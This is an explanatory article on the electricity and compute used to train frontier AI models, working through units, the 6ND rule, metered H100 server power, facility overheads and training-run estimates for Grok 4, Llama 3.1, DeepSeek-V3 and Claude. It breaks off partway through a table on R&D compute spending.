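# The energy and compute cost of frontier AI models, and what it implies about how efficiently they learn

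## The units: watts, operations, tokens and three kinds of efficiency

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that read and write text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company makes one by running an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialized chips for weeks or months, which uses electricity throughout. The model continues to use electricity after release because every answer takes more arithmetic.

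How much energy and compute frontier models use matters to grid operators and investors, and also to a more theoretical dispute about how efficiently the models learn. A human brain learns for twenty years on about 20 watts, whereas training a single frontier model can consume hundreds of gigawatt-hours. Some people take this contrast as evidence that today's models learn very badly and that far better methods have yet to be found. Judging that claim requires a few units, two formulas and a distinction between the three meanings of "efficiency" used in the debate.

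### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and it is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is the total used over time, so a 10-watt light bulb that is on for an hour uses 10 watt-hours. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide published by the research group Epoch AI, gives some everyday figures for comparison. An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, so one gigawatt-hour would supply a little over 90 households for a year. A free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, less than a 10-watt bulb uses in five minutes. That figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

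News reports often confuse power with energy. A "one-gigawatt data center" draws one gigawatt of power at full load, which adds up to 24 GWh of energy per day. Similarly, we can't compare the brain's 20 watts with a training run's gigawatt-hours without first deciding how many hours of brain activity to count.

### Operations, chips and GPU-days

Computer scientists count arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Recent frontier models take around 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Ostrovsky, who adds that this would take about 400 million years if everyone on Earth did one operation a second.

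The chips that do this work are accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many multiplications at once. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. Its rated power, the maximum continuous draw specified by Nvidia, is 700 watts, but its actual draw has to be measured. A GPU-day is one GPU running for 24 hours, so a thousand GPU-days can mean a thousand GPUs running for one day or one GPU running for a thousand days.

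The number of operations in a GPU-day depends on the chip's peak speed and its utilization, the share of that peak that does useful training work. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical utilization in large training runs. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilization, it performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 2.9 million GPU-days.

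Figures given in chip time depend on which chip was used. Epoch AI uses the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model that took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on the V100, an older Nvidia chip with an eighth of the H100's peak speed. At 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which H100s at 40% utilization would finish in about 230 GPU-days.

### How a language model learns

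A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained their models on a collection of web pages in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it does with the tokens it reads. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

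Training starts with pretraining. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token follows and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and a checker or a second model scores the attempts. The training program then makes the successful ones more likely. The 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes RL as a way to manufacture data, in which developers use compute to generate many attempts, find the good ones, and train the model to predict them much as it earlier learned to predict web text. In one common method, the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts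 at each task. RL works only if the model already has some chance of success, because otherwise there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Ostrovsky notes that developers use several times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models, so a figure for the final run leaves out most of the project's compute.

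Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed while the model produces output. A training run happens once per model, but the total energy and compute used for inference grow with every request.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A simple rule connects parameters and tokens to operations:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

In the approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND*, *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain the 6 as the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, or 4.

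For a small case, take a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text:

6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, lists this exact combination and total. At the H100 rate worked out above, the run would take about three and a half GPU-days. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a smaller open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a barely coherent chatbot on eight H100s in four hours, or 1.3 GPU-days, for about $100. A frontier run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes around two million times as much chip time as Karpathy's project.

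The rule is an approximation with three limits that matter in practice. First, many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, so *N* should count only the active parameters. Both Epoch AI and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, count this way. Second, the rule omits the work of relating each token to the others in a passage. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore that work because their passages were only 1,024 tokens long, but it can become substantial with very long passages. Third, the rule describes pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate attempts before it can be trained on any of them, and generating them takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.

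The same 2 operations per active parameter per token give a rough estimate of the compute used for inference. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 500 tokens performs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 500 = 10<sup>14</sup> operations, which is about Ostrovsky's figure for a chatbot's reply.

### From chips to electricity

Energy needs a second formula. In words, it is the number of chips, times the average power per chip, times the hours they run, times the overheads. In symbols:

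*E* = *n* × *P* × *t* × *k*

Here *n* is the number of chips, *P* their average power, *t* the time and *k* a multiplier for the building's other electricity use. This formula doesn't include parameters or tokens. Chip time is the only link between the two formulas. The number of operations determines how many GPU-days a run needs, and the GPU-days determine how much electricity it uses.

Epoch AI used this formula to estimate the energy used to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. For *n* × *t*, it used 246 million H100-hours, or a little over 10 million GPU-days. For *P*, it used three quarters of the chip's rated 700 watts, since chips in training usually average about that share of their peak draw. For *k*, it multiplied a factor of 2.03 for the other hardware by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses. This gives about 310 GWh. The chip-hours are uncertain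 because they rest on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI itself describes as often vague.

A data center draws much more power than its GPUs do. For data centers with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI divides this overhead into three layers. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside it, because it also contains ordinary processors and the links between chips. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. This last factor is the facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The three factors multiply to 2.44, so the GPUs use only about 41% of the electricity.

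That PUE applies at peak load. For its database, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.08 in 2025, taken from Google's disclosures, and a server factor of 1.82, which multiply to a total overhead of just under 2. Using one set of overheads instead of the other changes an energy estimate by about a quarter.

### Three kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A teenager who can drive after about 20 hours of practice is sample-efficient, if one counts only the hours behind the wheel.

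Compute efficiency measures how few operations a learner needs to reach a given level. Two students might study the same textbook for an exam and get the same mark, though one read it once and the other read it five times. Both used the same data, but the first did a fifth of the work.

Energy efficiency is a measure of how few joules a computer or a brain uses for each operation or task. A device can be energy-efficient without learning anything. An LED lamp, for example, gives the same light as a filament bulb but uses far less electricity.

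A learner can do well on one kind of efficiency and badly on another. The student who reads a single book five times learns a good deal from it but spends more time. The same trade-off applies to language models. The version of the compute rule that Epoch AI uses also multiplies by the number of passes over the data, so four passes over a text take four times as many operations as one but require no new text.

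Size has a similar effect. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same performance on fewer tokens. Each token then takes more operations, because it passes through more parameters. If a model with ten times the parameters could match a smaller one on half the text, it would need five times the operations by the 6*ND* rule, making it more efficient in data but less efficient in compute. The two kinds of efficiency do not always conflict. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best use of a fixed compute budget was to train a very large model and stop well before it had learned all it could. Beyond the best size for a given budget, though, every further saving in data requires more operations.

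Energy efficiency can improve without any change in how efficiently a model learns. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. Repeating last year's training run on chips improved by that much, with the same text and program, would take almost 30% less electricity but the same number of tokens and operations.

### The argument from inefficiency

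Training a frontier model takes millions of GPU-days. It also takes far more data than a person needs. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that someone who takes in about 2,000 words an hour reaches adulthood on some 200 million tokens, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. People often infer from these figures that much better learning methods must exist, because the brain already learns from so little data. On this view, whoever finds such a method could get far more capability out of chips that are already running, and progress could be sudden.

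People clearly learn from few words and on little power, which is evidence about sample efficiency and energy efficiency. It is harder to draw conclusions about chips from this, because a sudden jump in AI capability on existing hardware would require a gain in compute efficiency. The brain might need little data precisely because it does a great deal of computation on each experience, using operations that take very little energy. If so, copying its method would reduce the amount of training text needed without saving many GPU-days.

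Different parts of the argument need different evidence. Engineers can meter the power that a chip or server draws. Whole training runs are harder to measure because few developers publish their chip-hours, so analysts have to estimate them from what the companies disclose. Epoch AI treats its "confident" estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of about 31. It classes its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative because the details came from secondhand reports. Prices, contracts and company accounts show how spending on compute compares with spending on data.

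Judging whether models learn badly requires comparing them with people, and the results depend heavily on what counts as a person's training data. Theory and controlled experiments can test whether a larger model or a different method needs less text. Historical trends show how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of capability has fallen. But when a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and it warns against using those figures to study how scores depend on compute.

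## What an H100 draws, and the energy in one GPU-day

Nvidia's 700-watt specification for an H100 covers only the chip. The energy in a GPU-day is nearly twice as high when measured at the building's grid connection.

### One server on a meter

AI companies publish few energy measurements, so outside researchers usually estimate training energy by multiplying GPU-hours by a rated power. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) compares a server's rated power with its actual draw. The server, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, held eight H100s and was rated at 10.2 kW. The researchers measured its draw at the rack's power distribution units, so the figures include everything inside the server but not the cooling equipment on the rack door.

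The server trained ResNet, an image classifier, from scratch on 50,000 small images, once with each of two batch sizes (the number of images processed before each parameter update). It then trained Llama2-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to answer questions about images. To find an upper limit on power draw, the researchers ran a stress test that filled most of the memory and kept the GPUs and CPUs busy with arithmetic.

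| Job | Median draw | Time GPUs were busy | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – | – |
| ResNet, 512 images per batch | 4.68 kW | 36% | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh |
| ResNet, 4,096 images per batch | 6.26 kW | 77% | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh |
| Llama2-13b | 7.92 kW | 93% | 8 hours | 62 kWh |
| Stress test | 8.43 kW | 100% | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh |

The Llama run peaked at 8.42 kW and the stress test at 8.48 kW, both about 17% below the rating. A rating has to be safe for sizing cables and cooling, because providing too little power does more harm than providing too much. Brookhaven wired its racks for five such servers at the rated draw plus a margin, and Latif and colleagues concluded that the wiring could support a sixth.

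The two ResNet runs made the same 200 passes over the same images, but the run with small batches used four times as much energy. It took five times as long, and its GPUs were idle for nearly two thirds of that time. The server drew only a quarter less power while the GPUs were idle.

The study tested one server with one cooling system, and memory, fans and processors differ between vendors. A single server also never has to wait for another one. The models were small by frontier standards, and the Llama run was fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), whereas most of a frontier model's compute has traditionally gone into pretraining.

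### More servers, and cooler ones

Some of the same researchers dealt with the last two problems in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which combined the Brookhaven data with public measurements from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that rents out H100 servers. The largest job in the company's data was a benchmark version of GPT-3 pretraining, for a model with 175 billion parameters, which ran on 64 servers for 57 minutes. Each server averaged 7.67 kW, slightly less than the single Brookhaven server drew with Llama. Even the most demanding jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rated 10.2 kW.

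Estimating energy from rated power can give errors in either direction. Across these jobs, multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's 700 watts gave an average error of 27% against the metered energy, mostly because it leaves out the rest of the server. Using the server's rating instead gave estimates that were 37% too high. Newkirk and colleagues fitted a more accurate rule, in which a server training a language model draws its idle 1.86 kW plus an amount that increases with the arithmetic in each training step, levelling off towards 6.89 kW. On jobs left out of the fit, the rule's average error was about 5%.

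Their recordings also show that power during language-model training jumps up and down in a square wave, because the servers repeatedly pause together to exchange results or load data. For a cluster of 80,000 chips, they estimate swings of about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds, which a local grid may struggle to absorb. The energy in a GPU-day depends only on the average power, so these swings don't affect the calculation here.

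Cooling also changes the average. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compares two servers running the same jobs on eight H100s each, one cooled by fans and the other by liquid flowing through plates on the GPUs and CPUs. While fine-tuning five language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the air-cooled server drew 6.1 to 6.6 kW and the liquid-cooled one 5.0 to 5.3 kW. The GPUs accounted for only about 160 watts of the difference. Most of the rest probably came from the fans, since the air-cooled server had eight and the liquid-cooled one had four.

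The abstract emphasizes a 17% speed gain from liquid cooling more than the power saving. That gain came from a stress test in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than the formats used to train language models. In the fine-tuning runs, the two servers' speeds differed by 1% or less, and without repeat runs that difference may be noise. The power saving is much clearer, though the servers had different processors. Nobody metered the pumps and chillers that took over some of the fans' work, so saving 1 kW at the server may not reduce the building's draw from the grid by 1 kW.

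### From the chip to the building

An H100 on its own uses at most 0.7 kW × 24 hours = 16.8 kWh in a day, which assumes it runs at full rated power throughout. In the air-cooled fine-tuning runs, each GPU averaged less, between 457 and 489 watts.

The whole Brookhaven server, including its eight GPUs, drew a metered 8.42 kW at its peak, or 1.05 kW per GPU. At that rate, each GPU-day takes about 25 kWh. At the median draw of the Llama run, it would take just under 24 kWh. The GPUs' rated power adds up to 5.6 kW, so at least 2.3 kW of the median draw went to the rest of the server.

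For the whole facility, Epoch AI's method for Grok 4 multiplies the chip's rating by the factors for other hardware, for cooling and electrical losses, and for average draw:

700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 1,280 W, or about 31 kWh a day

Most of the factor of 2.03 comes from hardware inside the server. The server's 10.2 kW rating is 1.82 times the 5.6 kW rating of its eight GPUs, and network switches and other shared machines add about 11% on top. The metering supports the factor of 0.75 well, since the busiest servers averaged 76% of their rated power.

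| What the figure includes | Power per GPU | Energy per GPU-day |
|---|---|---|
| Chip at rated power | 700 W | 16.8 kWh |
| Metered server, median of the Llama run | 990 W | 23.8 kWh |
| Metered server, peak | 1,050 W | 25.3 kWh |
| Whole facility, Newkirk and colleagues | 1,130 W | 27.2 kWh |
| Whole facility, Epoch AI | 1,280 W | 30.7 kWh |

The 27 kWh figure comes from Newkirk and colleagues' estimate for a hypothetical 90-day training run on 20,000 H100s in Iowa. Their fitted rule gave 7.3 kW per server. They applied a PUE of 1.1, which Google's parent company had reported for its own sites, and added a further 10% for electrical losses. The total was 49 GWh over 1.8 million GPU-days, or 27 kWh per GPU-day. Epoch AI's figure of 31 kWh is 13% higher and may be slightly too high for an efficient site, but it is a reasonable approximation and close to an average American household's daily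 use.

By Epoch AI's factors, the GPUs at a site full of GB200 systems get about 41 of every 100 watts. The rest of the server gets 22, switches and management machines get 9, and the building gets the remaining 28 or 29.

Epoch AI's factors for H100s multiply to the same total, 2.44, but split it differently, with 42 of every 100 watts going to the other computing equipment and only 17 to the building. This is partly because the PUE of 1.4 for GB200 sites describes a site at full load, whereas PUE is normally an average over the year. The way cooling is counted probably also contributes. A fan inside a server counts as computing equipment, while a chiller outside counts as the building's overhead, and GB200 systems rely on liquid cooling. An operator who replaces fans with liquid cooling can save energy and still report a worse PUE, because the computing equipment's share shrinks.

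### Operations per day and joules per operation

Converting a GPU-day into an amount of computation requires the chip's peak speed. For ordinary training on an H100, that is about 989 trillion, or 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>, operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Nvidia's specifications prominently list twice that speed, 1,979 trillion. According to a footnote in the datasheet, the higher figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a fixed pattern, and the speed without it is half as high. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern.

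At 40% utilization, this peak gives 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per GPU-day. Rounding the peak up to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s gives 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

The energy per operation is the facility's power per GPU divided by the operations it gets each second:

1,280 W ÷ (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>-12</sup> joules per FLOP

Each floating-point operation on an H100 takes about three trillionths of a joule in practice. Dividing the chip's 700 watts by its peak speed gives 0.7 trillionths, so the actual energy is about 4.6 times what the datasheet suggests. Running below peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the power used by the rest of the server and the building accounts for the other 1.8.

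Utilization is the least certain number in this calculation. If the power stays at 1,280 watts, the result moves like this:

| Utilization | FLOP per GPU-day | Joules per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 6.5 × 10<sup>-12</sup> |
| 30% | 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>-12</sup> |
| 40% | 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>-12</sup> |
| 50% | 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>-12</sup> |

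A chip draws somewhat less power when it does less, so the table slightly overstates the extra energy needed at low utilization. But the Brookhaven server used more than a fifth of its peak power while idle, and more than half while its GPUs were busy only 36% of the time, so the same work still takes more energy when it is done slowly.

The 93% in the Brookhaven table can't replace the 40% utilization assumed here, because it measures how much of the time the GPU was busy. Monitoring software counts a GPU as busy whenever any program is running on it, however little arithmetic gets done. In the cooling benchmark, Latif and colleagues recorded GPUs that were busy 93–96% of the time while performing 35 to 39 trillion operations per second, roughly 4% of the 16-bit peak. Each operation used more than 20 trillionths of a joule, counting only the server's energy. They were using QLoRA, a form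 of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and each GPU handled just four examples at a time. A well-tuned pretraining run achieves much higher utilization.

GPUs waste some energy waiting for one another. When a developer spreads a model over many chips, some have more to do than others, and those that finish early still draw power until the rest catch up. Nvidia's *Maximize AI Factory Energy Efficiency Through Full-Stack Inference and Training Optimizations* describes work with University of Michigan researchers on slowing the lightly loaded chips so that all of them finish together. The slowed chips use less energy for the same work, and the run takes no longer. Nvidia aims to save up to about 25%, which would lower the joules per operation without changing the chips or what the model learns.

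### Newer chips

The H100 dates from 2022. Nvidia followed it with the Blackwell generation in 2024 and then with Rubin, which is now in full production. Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kW per GPU when all of the site's power is counted. The comparable figure for an H100 at peak load is 1.7 kW, using Epoch AI's overheads. The peak speeds below are all without sparsity.

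| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power per GPU | 1.7 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s |
| Operations per joule, 16-bit | 0.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Operations per joule, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 7.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

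A Rubin site would therefore get nearly three times as many 16-bit operations per joule, and six times as many 8-bit ones. This comparison slightly favors Rubin, because Nvidia's 2.5 kW assumes software that moves power between racks as needed, which lets the operator install more chips than the site could run at full power at once. Compared with the H100's average of 1.28 kW, the gains are about 2 and 4.5 times. The Rubin numbers are also the manufacturer's design figures, and the H100 server's rated power was about 20% above its highest metered draw.

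Blackwell is the chip generation between the H100's and Rubin. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about three times as many operations per watt as the A100 from 2020, and that a current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts. Tom's Hardware reports that a Rubin GPU reaches 35 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second when training in a 4-bit format, 3.5 times as many as Blackwell. Power draw has risen much less. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* cites early guidance of roughly 1.8 kW for the Rubin chip, 0.4 kW more than the one before it.

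A chip's power is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second. Power has risen because operations per second have grown faster than the energy per operation has fallen. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits switches fewer transistors, but designers have used the savings to fit in more arithmetic. Nvidia now packages several pieces of silicon as one GPU. Rubin has two for computing, and the version planned for 2027 has four. Doubling the silicon roughly doubles both speed and power, so the energy per operation stays about the same.

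Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown by about 60% a year since 2015, while operations per joule have grown by about 40% a year. If both rates hold, power per chip rises by around 14% a year (1.6 ÷ 1.4 = 1.14).

The 40% annual efficiency gain may be too high. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years, which is consistent with 40%. The 2026 guide also gives 40%, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Its example of a threefold gain between the A100 in 2020 and the B200 in 2024 is closer to the slower rate, at about 32% a year. At 29%, energy per operation falls by a little under a quarter each year, instead of by almost 30%.

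How long the trend can continue depends partly on number formats. Assuming the 1.8 kW figure, a Rubin chip performs only about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as an H100, which is four years older. Growth of 40% a year would have made that nearly four times. For 8-bit operations, the gain is 3.4 times. Much of the recent improvement therefore benefits only developers who can train in shorter formats without making the model worse. Epoch AI notes that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room to shrink further. Future gains will have to come mainly from transistor density and chip design, which can still improve.

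## What whole training runs consume

A GPU-day on an H100 uses roughly 27 to 31 kWh, so anyone who knows how many GPU-days a training run took can estimate its electricity use fairly closely. For the most capable models, outsiders usually have to infer the number of GPU-days, which causes most of the error in estimates of training energy.

### How outsiders count GPU-days

The simplest way to estimate the GPU-days a training run used is to multiply the number of chips in the cluster by the length of the run. Developers often announce the size of a cluster, but they seldom reveal how much of it a run occupied, or for how long. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, an analyst can instead calculate the total operations with the 6*ND* rule and divide by the number a GPU performs in a day. That requires guessing the utilization, and raising the guess from 30%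 to 50% cuts the estimated GPU-days by 40%.

Another method starts from a company's power supply or bills. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak speed. Dividing the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible hourly prices gives a broadly similar number. But both calculations measure OpenAI's whole stock of chips, so they don't show how many trained a particular model.

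### Grok 4

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 10.25 million GPU-days, based on what xAI had made public about training the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled training up. At the 1.28 kW per GPU calculated earlier, which covers the whole facility, that is about 315 GWh, close to Epoch AI's published 310 GWh.

The chip's 700-watt rating is the only firm input, and it applies only if xAI bought the SXM version of the H100. The overheads are general assumptions, since nobody outside xAI has metered its site. The hours are even less certain because they depend on the guess about scaling.

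The table below varies the hours by a factor of three in each direction, the margin Epoch AI allows for estimates it calls "confident". It also varies the facility's power per GPU. Newkirk and colleagues calculated the low value for an efficient site in Iowa, and the high value assumes that cooling and electrical losses add 40% instead of 20%.

| H100-hours | 1.13 kW per GPU | 1.28 kW per GPU | 1.49 kW per GPU |
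|---|---|---|---|
| 82 million | 93 GWh | 100 GWh | 120 GWh |
| 246 million | 280 GWh | 310 GWh | 370 GWh |
| 738 million | 830 GWh | 940 GWh | 1,100 GWh |

The choice of overheads changes the estimate of Grok 4's training energy by less than a fifth in either direction. A better estimate would therefore require better information about chip time, and more careful metering of servers would hardly help.

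The capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's site in Memphis, limits how many GPU-hours Grok 4's training could have used. According to Epoch AI's records of large data centers, the site had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s from September 2024 and 200,000 from February 2025. If every chip had run continuously until the end of June 2025, just before Grok 4's release, the site would have delivered roughly a billion GPU-hours. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about a quarter of that, which is believable. The figure in the bottom row of the table would require about 70%, which is hard to reconcile with the site's other work.

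Ostrovsky equates the training of Grok 4 with a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans. That comparison uses total US energy consumption per person, including motor fuel and industrial gas. Counting household electricity alone, 310 GWh would supply about 29,000 homes for a year.

The power for Colossus came mostly from mobile gas turbines, which emit about 0.49 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh. Epoch AI uses this rate to estimate emissions of around 150,000 tons for Grok 4. Its water estimate, 750 million liters, is rougher because about three quarters of it comes from a general data center average of 1.8 liters per kWh, which may not reflect how xAI cooled Colossus.

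### Runs with published GPU-hours

Some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish how much chip time training took. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800-hours for DeepSeek-V3, which it released that December. The H800 is a variant of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips.

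| Model | GPU-days | FLOP | Energy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116,000 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.2–3.6 GWh | Published |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.29 million | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 35–39 GWh | Published |
| Grok 4 | 10.25 million | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 280–315 GWh | Estimated |

The energy column is based on 27 to 31 kWh per GPU-day. The operation counts for the first two models come from applying the 6*ND* rule to the sizes their developers published. The figure for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's, as reproduced on the website *Power & grid demand*.

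DeepSeek and Meta trained on similar amounts of text, 14.8 and 15.6 trillion tokens, yet DeepSeek's run took an eleventh of the GPU-days. The main reason is its mixture-of-experts design, which used only 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters for each token, whereas Meta's Llama used all 405 billion. DeepSeek still reported higher scores than Llama's on most benchmarks. The comparison is useful for judging how efficiently models learn because DeepSeek's run used far fewer operations and much less electricity, but almost as much data.

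Dividing operations by chip time also provides a check on each row. Llama's run works out at 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak and DeepSeek's at 33%, both within the usual range for large runs. DeepSeek's true utilization was lower, because it did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Grok 4 works out at about 57%, which is suspiciously high. At 40% utilization, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have taken 14.6 million GPU-days and about 450 GWh. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run. If not, the estimate of either operations or chip time is probably wrong.

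Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as having the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training it on H100s at 40% utilization would take about 840 GWh. The actual figure is probably lower, because most of OpenAI's computing power was already on newer, more efficient Blackwell chips by the end of 2025. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models.

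### Claude used less than outsiders thought

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law study, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Kaplan (2026) says that these included some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

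At the H100 rates used so far, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take 2.9 million GPU-days and 90 GWh, less than a third of the Grok 4 estimate. A run within this ceiling on operations could still use more energy, because reinforcement learning runs at much lower utilization than pretraining while the chips generate attempts. If half the operations ran at 40% utilization and half at 10%, the same 10<sup>26</sup> would take 7.3 million GPU-days and up to 220 GWh.

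One outside analyst has already revised his numbers. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He had no chip-hours to go on and reasoned partly from the profit margins on running the models. His old estimate assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, and his new one assumes 450 billion and 60:

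Old: 6 × (6.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (120 × 6.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>

New: 6 × (4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (60 × 4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>

Nesov cut his estimate of the operations by a factor of four but only halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He now thinks Anthropic trained in 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and an H100 processes 16-bit numbers at half the speed. An outsider's estimate can therefore be off by a factor of four for operations but only a factor of two for electricity.

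Among other estimates, those that work backwards from a model's abilities or price are the most likely to be too high, because they assume that a developer gets about as much out of each operation as its predecessors did. The Grok 4 estimate starts from chip time, so Kaplan's disclosure doesn't directly affect it. Anthropic may also be unusual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The disclosure also covers only "most" models, and Nesov reads it as consistent with Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. Still, when a developer has disclosed neither chips nor hours, it now seems sensible to make the margin of error wider below the estimate than above it.

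### The compute outside the final run

All the figures so far cover only final training runs. DeepSeek said its 2.788 million GPU hours excluded earlier research and experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much such figures omit at three companies.

Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations used to train each released model, along with ranges of chip utilization and hourly chip prices. They matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later, since companies pay for the compute before the model comes out. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

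| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
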